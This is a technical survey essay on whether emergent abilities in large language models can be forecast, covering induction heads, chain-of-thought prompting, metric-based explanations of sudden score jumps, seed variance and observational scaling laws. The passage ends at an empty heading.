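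Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in their training. To measure how well a model used its context, they calculated how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same interval, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model was better at completing "Dursleys" after the change than before it. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

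They also ran experiments to test whether induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models can't form induction heads, because the pair of heads involved needs two layers, and these models never got much better at using context. They then modified the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. Even one-layer models then improved, and deeper models improved earlier in training. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models and had only 15 snapshots of each one's training, so the heads could have formed at the same time as the improvement for some other reason.

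Induction heads may form suddenly because each head in the pair is of little use without the other, so training strongly reinforces them only once both have started to form. Other abilities might depend on several parts in the same way. But induction heads do not explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers and the next smaller model could not, because they form in every model with more than one layer, and the benefit from context afterwards is about the same in models of very different sizes. They also form at such a regular point in training that a developer who knows about them can predict roughly when they will appear. An abrupt change can therefore be predictable, although nobody could have predicted this one before the first few models had gone through it.

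*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) connects sudden abilities to model size more directly. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. Below that number, the ability is absent even under lenient scoring. Developers choose the number of layers, so for a task like this they could know in advance whether a model will fall below the minimum. But someone has to work out the minimum first, which is far easier for an artificial retrieval task than for writing a legal brief.

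### Abilities found after training

Even when a model is finished, its developer may not know what it can do. Bowman writes, for example, that people appear to have discovered only after training that GPT-3 could do few-shot learning on practical tasks. This is at best half right, given what OpenAI's researchers had already seen in GPT-2. His other, stronger example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer.

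Within months of GPT-3's release, people outside OpenAI were getting it to work through problems in steps. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) credits several users who had posted their experiments online. Zachary Robertson improved the model's mathematics with a dialogue that guided it to break a problem into steps. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid did much the same through AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell thought this worked because the model can do little reasoning between one token and the next, so it does better when the reasoning is part of the text.

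They also found that GPT-3 could do more without examples than OpenAI's prompts had shown. They tested French-to-English translation on a model they believed was the 13-billion-parameter version, using BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference translation. With OpenAI's prompt, the model scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. With no examples and a prompt that just labeled each language by name, followed by a colon, it scored 33.3.

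The first large set of measurements for chain-of-thought prompting came in January 2022, about 20 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only the final answer, the model answered 27. After an example that showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The measurements used eight solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

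| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 series | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The method tripled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models but lowered those of the small models, which produced fluent reasoning that made no sense. A developer who tried it on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to save money would probably have abandoned it.

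The GPT-3 models in the table are later versions of the ones OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions, and Wei and colleagues had to presume their sizes. The 46.9% therefore doesn't show what the original model could have achieved in May 2020. The evidence for that model is mostly the users' demonstrations, which suggest that it had some of the ability but don't show how much.

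Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations on the largest LaMDA model. To check whether writing more tokens helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers, they had it write a row of dots in place of the working. It solved 6.4% of the problems, about the same as with no working. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, so the model was using the steps to reach its answer.

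In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed that a model could be prompted to reason step by step without solved examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of the largest instruction-trained GPT-3 model from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, however, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

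If OpenAI had forecast the 10.4% exactly, the forecast would have been correct for the prompt it specified. But it would have been a poor guide to what people could do with the model once they knew the sentence, even though the model's parameters hadn't changed. Developers can now account for chain-of-thought prompting in their forecasts, but not for techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why no list of tests is complete

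The remaining argument for the view is based on the number of possible prompts. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and its prompts could be 200 times longer. Because developers can try only a tiny fraction of these, Ganguli and colleagues think some abilities may go unnoticed. This argument would hold even if every score rose smoothly with model size.

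Ganguli and colleagues use AI Dungeon as an example. Its developer had given GPT-3 extra training for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could steer the game to any topic and so use GPT-3's general abilities. That is how KaryoKleptid got it to do mathematics. The researchers worry more about harmful uses. To illustrate the risk, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task for which they think nobody should use such a model. Few developers would test for this ability, so a model could improve at it without anyone noticing.

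However, prompts greatly outnumber abilities. Millions of addition problems test much the same skill, so a developer can learn a lot from a varied sample of prompts. The argument that particular abilities cannot be predicted is strongest for skills the sample leaves out, such as programming, which OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 did not cover.

### Whether emergent abilities are only few-shot learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that most supposedly emergent abilities are not emergent. Researchers had usually tested for them with solved examples in the prompt, or on models trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues argue that a model that succeeds under these conditions may be learning the task from the examples, so its success doesn't show that it already had the ability. They also argue that this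 few-shot learning is predictable, because smaller models show it to a lesser degree.

To separate the two, they tested 20 models from four families, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks. Twenty-one tasks came from BIG-Bench, including 14 that earlier work had classed as emergent in GPT-3 and seven that it had not. The last was GSM8K. They ran each task with five examples in the prompt and with none. The crucial results come from GPT-3 models that had no instruction training and were given no examples.

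Under these conditions, the largest model did no better than guessing on 9 of the 22 tasks. On another 9 it beat guessing, but only by about as much as the smaller models' scores suggested. On the other 4 it did better than those scores suggested. Lu and colleagues discount 2 of these because the model scored less than five percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. The other 2 tested grammar with nonsense words and knowledge about Hinduism, and they attribute the model's success on these to linguistic skill and memory. They conclude that they found no emergent reasoning.

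They explain instruction-trained models similarly, suggesting that the extra training teaches a model to treat an instruction as if it were a set of examples. To test this, they compared a 6.7-billion-parameter model that was given examples but had no instruction training with a much smaller model that had instruction training but was given no examples. The two models beat guessing on largely the same tasks. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if some tasks were easier than others.

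The experiments are good evidence that many abilities on the emergent list depend on examples in the prompt, but they help much less in predicting those abilities. If few-shot learning improves smoothly with model size, a developer may be able to forecast how well a model will learn from examples on average. However, GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition and on reversing words both came from few-shot prompts, so OpenAI could not have used this fact to predict that only the addition score would rise.

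Lu and colleagues draw a reassuring conclusion about safety and extend it to GPT-4 and to models of any size, although the largest model they tested had 175 billion parameters. They accept that people can misuse language models. Someone who wants help with a dangerous task can put five examples in the prompt, so a developer assessing this risk has to predict how the model will perform when given examples.

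## The view that sudden jumps come from the way answers are scored

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a sudden jump in scores can come from the scoring rule. Models may improve steadily as they get larger, but if the rule hides their early progress, their scores stay near zero and then rise sharply. If this is right, developers can see a new ability coming by choosing a better scoring rule.

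### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts with the loss per token on the correct answer, ℓ. The model gives each correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). If ℓ falls smoothly as models get larger, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer has n tokens and the scoring rule gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's chance of getting a token right doesn't depend on how it did on the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

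p^n = e^(−nℓ)

The expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). This is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call the token edit distance, the number of tokens a person would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The table compares the two ways of scoring.

| Loss per answer token | p | Expected wrong tokens in a 5-token answer | Exact-match score, 5 tokens | Exact-match score, 20 tokens |
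|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 7.8% | 0.004% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 77.4% | 35.8% |

If each row represents a model ten times larger than the one above it, the number of wrong tokens halves with each tenfold increase in size, while the exact-match score on five-token answers rises from 8% to 77%. On 20-token answers, the two smallest models appear unable to do the task, although the second makes half as many mistakes as the first. To get the same score on an answer four times as long, a model needs a loss per token four times lower, so the score on longer answers rises at a larger model size.

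We can test this view on GPT-3's three-digit addition. The model with 13 billion parameters scored under 10%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80.2%. If every answer had four tokens, p, the probability of getting each token right, rose from less than 0.56 to about 0.95, and the expected number of wrong tokens fell from more than 1.75 to about 0.2. But a token can hold several digits, so the answers may have been shorter. If they had only two tokens, p rose from less than 0.32 to about 0.90. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the jump, but a smaller part if the answers have fewer tokens.

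The derivation assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent and that the loss on the answer tokens falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is false, but find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Scaling laws don't guarantee the second, because they describe only the average loss over all text, so it has to be tested experimentally.

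### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

In the first of three kinds of test, Schaeffer and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it would if each token had the same independent chance of being correct. This is the most direct evidence for their view, because only the scoring changed. But the largest of the four models was 26 times the size of the next, so the data can't rule out an abrupt change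 between those two sizes.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, where Wei, Tay and colleagues had found many of their emergent abilities. If an ability really appears suddenly, it should do so under any reasonable scoring rule. Of 39 rules in use on BIG-Bench, at most 5 ever showed a possible emergent ability. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and the usual all-or-nothing rule for multiple-choice questions together accounted for more than 92% of the cases. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice rule was replaced with the Brier score, which is smoother.

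The 92% figure from the survey of scoring rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway, most abilities of any kind would show up under them. The method Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps is also open to criticism. They took the difference between a model family's best and worst scores and divided it by the typical size of a step from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result is 85/10 = 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. The paper also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, where it finds that changing the metric does not make performance predictable.

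Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that some jumps should occur by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They estimate that this gives about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, although the figures multiply to 88,000. Even with 88,000 combinations, a few graphs could easily show a sudden jump by chance.

In the last set of tests, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly at some cutoffs. They got a similar result with transformers that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only when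 a model classified every image in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps in language models.

Schaeffer's public statements were bolder than the paper. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, he says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

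### Success rates too low to see

A test with too few questions can also make progress look sudden. A model that solves one addition problem in 10,000 would score zero about 82% of the time on a test of 2,000 problems, the size OpenAI used for GPT-3. A model ten times worse would nearly always score zero too, so the test would usually not show a tenfold improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, they found all four GPT-3 models did better than chance, even when scored by exact match.

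In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues increased the number of attempts at each question instead of the number of questions. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. If r is 1 and the first correct answer arrives on the 4,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.025%. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

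They then tested whether these tiny success rates could support a forecast. They trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, in one series on computer code and in another on a mixture of code and general text. For a model with N parameters, they expected a success rate of

exp(−cN^(−α))

This is the formula from the previous derivation, with cN^(−α) as the total loss on the answer. They fitted c and α to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used the result to predict the success rate of the largest model. They did this once with a single curve for the whole benchmark and once with a separate curve for each question, whose predictions they averaged. Besides HumanEval, they used two benchmarks from BIG-Bench, in which the model has to work out dates and name a film from a row of emoji.

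| Benchmark and training data | Measured success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues highlight an error of 0.05% in their summary, which is the best of the four results for their more detailed method. The worst, on Emoji Movie, is 19%. They also extrapolated only a short way, since their largest model was just 1.6 times the size of the next. It is still impressive that the forecasts worked at all for success rates of a fraction of a percent. People had cited Emoji Movie as an emergent ability, but Hu and colleagues found measurable, steadily improving performance in models that an ordinary test would have scored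 at about zero. This supports the scoring view better than a change of metric does, because they measured the chance of a fully correct answer, which is what people originally wanted to know.

PassUntil only works on tasks that a model almost never gets right by guessing. On a four-option question, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and that noise hides any small improvement.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that the scoring view does not explain well. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up a deliberately strange pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, performance improved faster and faster compared with the formula. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded so rarely that some data were missing.

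Hu and colleagues prove that this acceleration can't arise just because an answer requires several correct steps, if the success rate on each step follows the formula. When some steps improve faster than others, the whole answer improves quickly at first because the easy steps do. Later the hardest step holds it back, and growth slows compared with the formula. The researchers suggest instead that a model contains several circuits that can each solve the task, so a circuit that starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over. A curve based on two circuits fitted their data better, but they call their check of this explanation superficial. They had only 20 questions per task, and they fitted the curves to results they already had instead of predicting new ones.

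### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote the best-known reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested each model on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

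On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores rose gradually. Du and colleagues therefore found a point where improvement begins, which is less sudden than a leap from no ability to mastery.

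To check whether the scoring was responsible, they rescored the two exams with two smooth measures. The first was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which also started to improve only when the loss fell to about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on. It takes the difference between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one. These differences are squared, summed for each question and averaged over questions, and a lower score is better.

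The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that the models became more capable. On a four-option exam where each letter is right equally often, a model that is always certain the answer is A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. That is half the first model's Brier score, but the second model is no better at picking the right answer. In the experiments, models with a loss above 2.2 never scored below 0.75.

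Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If they are right about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curve mostly shows models becoming less confident in bad guesses. This is a serious objection to that test, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic results, where a lower edit distance means more of the answer is right.

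The thresholds may have more ordinary explanations. Du and colleagues tried smooth scores only on the two exams, so exact-match scoring could still account for the threshold on GSM8K. On the exams, the models may have been learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all, which is how earlier research had explained the jump on MMLU. However, it would be a coincidence if two unrelated causes produced a threshold at the same loss.

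A developer who knew the threshold could forecast the next model's loss and see whether it would reach that level. But the threshold is hard to find using small models. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, each on no more than 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four benchmarks. A developer with only those models could not have told from their scores that improvement would start at a loss of 2.2. Other developers can't simply reuse that number, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

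More recently, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reported that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time. This is evidence that models sometimes reorganize suddenly, but word length is far removed from any task a developer would want to forecast.

### Runs that learn a skill and runs that do not

Two training runs with the same architecture, data and hyperparameters produce different models, because the parameters start at random values and the training text comes in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually train one model of each size, so every point on a graph of scores against size depends partly on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models with many different seeds to find out how much luck matters (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025).

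In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

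Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 100% and the others 0%, and that 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The average score rises from 40% to 60%, but the most common score goes from 0% to 100%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues could get either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from the same experiment by choosing particular seeds.

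Successful runs did appear suddenly as the models grew, but at much smaller sizes than the typical jump. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Some runs succeeded once the models had three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, two attention heads per layer, but most succeeded only at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues interpret the point where the first successes appeared as the minimum capacity for the task.

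They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which is large if the model gets even one token badly wrong. The two groups remained, and this challenges the scoring view more strongly than a jump in a single series of models does, because it compares models of the same size.

Because training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues approximated it with an existing Qwen2.5 model of about 500 million parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, did this 80 times, and trained each version further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most versions scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because they didn't give answers in the required format.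 At 10%, they split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. At more than 20%, all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size reached that level with only 10% MMLU.

In the group that had split, the loss on the MMLU answers also showed two clusters, but the overall training loss did not. A developer watching the training loss would have seen 80 nearly identical runs, although some had learned to take a multiple-choice exam and others hadn't.

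Larger models are not always more consistent from one training run to the next. In an experiment on English grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the real rule and a superficial one based on word order. The test used sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Three-layer models mixed the rules and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models learned the real rule and scored 100%, but some learned the superficial one and scored 0%.

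These models are tiny by current standards, and retraining a damaged model is different from training one from scratch. The split on MMLU also mainly reflects the format of the answer, so it is weak evidence about knowledge. But if large models behave similarly, then for a skill near its threshold, developers should forecast the probability that a training run will produce the skill rather than a single score. Estimating that probability would require training small models with several seeds. OpenAI trained only one GPT-3 of each size, so the model with 13 billion parameters may have done poorly on three-digit addition by chance, though nobody has tested this.

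### Choosing the score beforehand

The scoring view has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, someone can find a score that improves smoothly for a given jump. In the strong version, a developer can choose that score before training the large model and use it to forecast what the model will be able to do. The evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues mostly supports the weak version, because they started from jumps that other people had already found. But they also advise forecasters to prefer smooth scores, or else to use enough test questions to measure low success rates.

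A developer who follows this advice still has to choose among many smooth scores, and at least one of them, the Brier score, can improve for reasons unrelated to the task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had strong models write solutions to problems from six difficult benchmarks, and measured how well 18 other models predicted each token of those solutions. They calculated 80 smooth scores from these predictions. One was how often the model's top choice matched the solution, with more weight on rare words.

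They then measured how closely each score's ranking of the 18 models matched the ranking by benchmark results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even with hindsight, the best single score averaged only 0.62, and it did much better on some benchmarks than on others. When they chose a score using some of the benchmarks and tested it on the rest, the average was 0.54. A combination of three scores reached 0.78, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text.

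So useful smooth scores exist, but a developer needs results from other models and other benchmarks to find them. Ranking finished models is also easier than predicting how a future one will perform. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extended curves from early in training to 18 times as much compute, with roughly half the error of other methods, but such a forecast is possible only after training has begun. Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregular behaviour of benchmark scores but don't eliminate it. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

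### Whether partial credit matters

A common reply to the scoring view is that people need whole answers. An invoice total with one wrong digit is useless, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone using the model, a rise from 8% to 77% is a real change in what it can do, even if the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. Hu and colleagues make this objection to substitute metrics, which they say can't explain why the exact-match score rises suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly holds that the dispute is about which score represents mastery of a task, as well as about the mathematical form of the score.

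The reply that users need fully correct answers is right, but the argument from Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't depend on valuing partial credit. If the exact-match score is p^n, where p is the chance of getting each token right and n is the number of tokens, a developer can forecast p and raise it to the power n to forecast the score. A sudden rise in the score can therefore be predictable.

How well this works depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a developer forecasts a p of 0.90 and the true value is 0.92. For a five-token answer, the forecast score is 59% and the actual score is 66%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a 20-token answer, the forecast is 12% and the actual score is 19%. For a 200-token answer, such as a short program, even an error of half a percentage point is serious, because a p of 0.990 gives a score of 13% and a p of 0.995 gives 37%.

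The formula also becomes less accurate for long answers. A programming problem can have many correct solutions, so the probability a model assigns to one reference solution understates its chance of success. A mistake early in a proof makes later mistakes more likely, which violates the assumption of independence. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can't calculate a success rate from the loss alone. They have to measure both on models that sometimes succeed, then work out how the two are related.

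Some tasks allow partial success. A translation with one clumsy word is still useful, and a reader might notice steady improvement from one model to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They knew of no study on whether people's judgments of a model change suddenly or gradually as it improves.

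## The view that the overall trend can be forecast even if single abilities cannot

Nobody could have predicted GPT-3's score on three-digit addition from the smaller models' results, but its overall performance may still have been about what people should have expected. Those who hold this view accept that scores on individual tasks jump, but think that forecasts of these scores are too high for some tasks and too low for others, so most of the errors cancel in an average.

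Errors in forecasts of single abilities cancel out less when they have a common cause. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on 25 benchmarks and typically misses each one by 15 percentage points. If the misses are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be off by 15/√25 = 3 points. If every pair of misses has a correlation of 0.2, the typical error rises to about 7 points. If an unforeseen training method lifts every score by 15 points, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

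### GPT-3 compared with smaller models

Lukas Finnveden made the case for GPT-3 in 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He first put all the benchmark scores on a common scale, where guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable result as 1:

(score − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

A model that gets 55% on a four-option test, where guessing gets 25% and the maximum is 100%, therefore scores (55 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.40. For some benchmarks Finnveden had to guess the maximum. He then sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and plotted the scores in each category against the logarithm of the model's loss. He drew straight lines through these points, and also S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first, steepen and level off near the maximum. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute it would take to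 reach a lower loss.

He concluded that GPT-3 continued the trend from the smaller models without accelerating it. This conclusion depends partly on how he averaged the benchmarks. When he counted every benchmark equally, as Brown and colleagues had, the average turned upwards at the largest model. Much of the upturn came from arithmetic, which had 10 benchmarks, while the typical category had four or five. The upturn was much less sharp when he counted every category equally.

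Arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI (the test of whether one sentence follows from another) did not follow the trend. Finnveden kept these categories in the average but did not extend straight lines through them. He thought models improved so fast at arithmetic and unscrambling because these are narrow tasks, which a model gets right consistently once it has found the trick. A reader suggested that the trick was to work out the individual digits and letters, which tokens hide, and predicted that much smaller models would match GPT-3 if developers split numbers into digits.

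In April 2022, Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compared the largest PaLM model's scores with the curves he had already fitted to the GPT-3 models. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE and on the trend for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It was below the trend on trivia questions, filling in missing words and working out what a pronoun refers to. On average, it was almost exactly on the trend.

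This is the pattern the view predicts, but the check was rough. Finnveden read the results off a graph and gave no figures for the size of the errors. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the number of parameters and tokens. He also warned that the weights in the average were arbitrary, and that two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the trend. When he added GPT-4 a year later, he had its scores on only four of his benchmarks. GPT-4 was above the trend on one, below on two and close on the other, and its average was again on the trend.

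### GPT-3 compared with the calendar

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published an exchange about whether AI would advance mostly continuously, as Christiano expected, or in sharp jumps, as Yudkowsky expected. In the discussion that followed, people who expected steady progress said that GPT-3 fitted their view much better than Yudkowsky's. One of them had plotted record results over time on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text used to test language models. GPT-3 suddenly lowered the error to a level that ordinary progress would have reached one or two years later. He called this a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one.

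GPT-3 could be on the trend in Finnveden's graph and one or two years early in this one because the graphs have different horizontal axes. Finnveden compared scores with the loss, which depends on compute, while this graph compares them with time. If a company suddenly spends much more on compute than anyone has before, its model can fit the compute trend and still be earlier than the trend over time predicts. Finnveden noted this and thought GPT-3 was arguably an example.

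The Penn Treebank graph is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view because it measures only how well a model predicts text, not what else it can do.

### A few skills behind many scores

Finnveden based his S-curves on eight models from one developer. Later research on many more models supported his choice of formula. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen found in 2024 that a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, related benchmark scores to scale most accurately.

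Models from different developers are hard to put on one graph, because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a few underlying skills, which they estimated from benchmark scores. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture the differences between models. One sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

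Two formulas then link compute to the score on a new task:

S = θ log C + ν

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

S is the list of three skill values and C is the training compute. Each family of models has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into skill. For example, ten times the compute raised the first skill by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 models but by only 0.13 in its older OPT models. The numbers β and α vary by task but are the same for every family, so a forecaster can estimate them from all the models together.

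Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted the second formula to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. For two tasks, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. For the other two, which were arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the 47 models could already do them. The table gives the typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) on a scale where a perfect score is 100.

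| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from skills |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also registered their formulas publicly in May 2024, and by September had tested them on 20 newer models. They report that the predictions held, including for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

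These results are stronger than this view requires, because they are forecasts of single abilities. The method also predicted the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. At 10^22 FLOP of compute, converted to the efficiency of Llama 2, the fitted curves give an accuracy of 2 or 3% with or without written reasoning. At 10^24 FLOP, they give 18% without it and 64% with it.

But the second formula requires knowing a model's skills, which Ruan and colleagues calculated from the model's scores on other benchmarks. For instance, they used GPT-4's scores on seven ordinary benchmarks to predict how well it would do as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. Their predictions were typically off by 1.5 points on one collection of tests and 6 on another. Nobody has such scores before a model is trained, so a forecaster would first have to predict its skills from compute,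 using smaller models from the same family, and any error would carry over into the final forecast. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws don't translate directly to decisions about pretraining.

The method also needs scores for every model on the same benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies it to a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 76.7% of the entries missing. Even with the gaps filled by estimates, the method did worse than one that uses every score available for a model.

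More recent work suggests that compute mostly improves the general skill. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, repeated the analysis on a larger set of models that had gone through post-training. Three components again captured about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. If this is right, a developer can expect more pretraining compute to produce a better model in general, but can't tell from the amount of compute whether the model will be unusually good at mathematics or writing code.

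### The Epoch Capabilities Index

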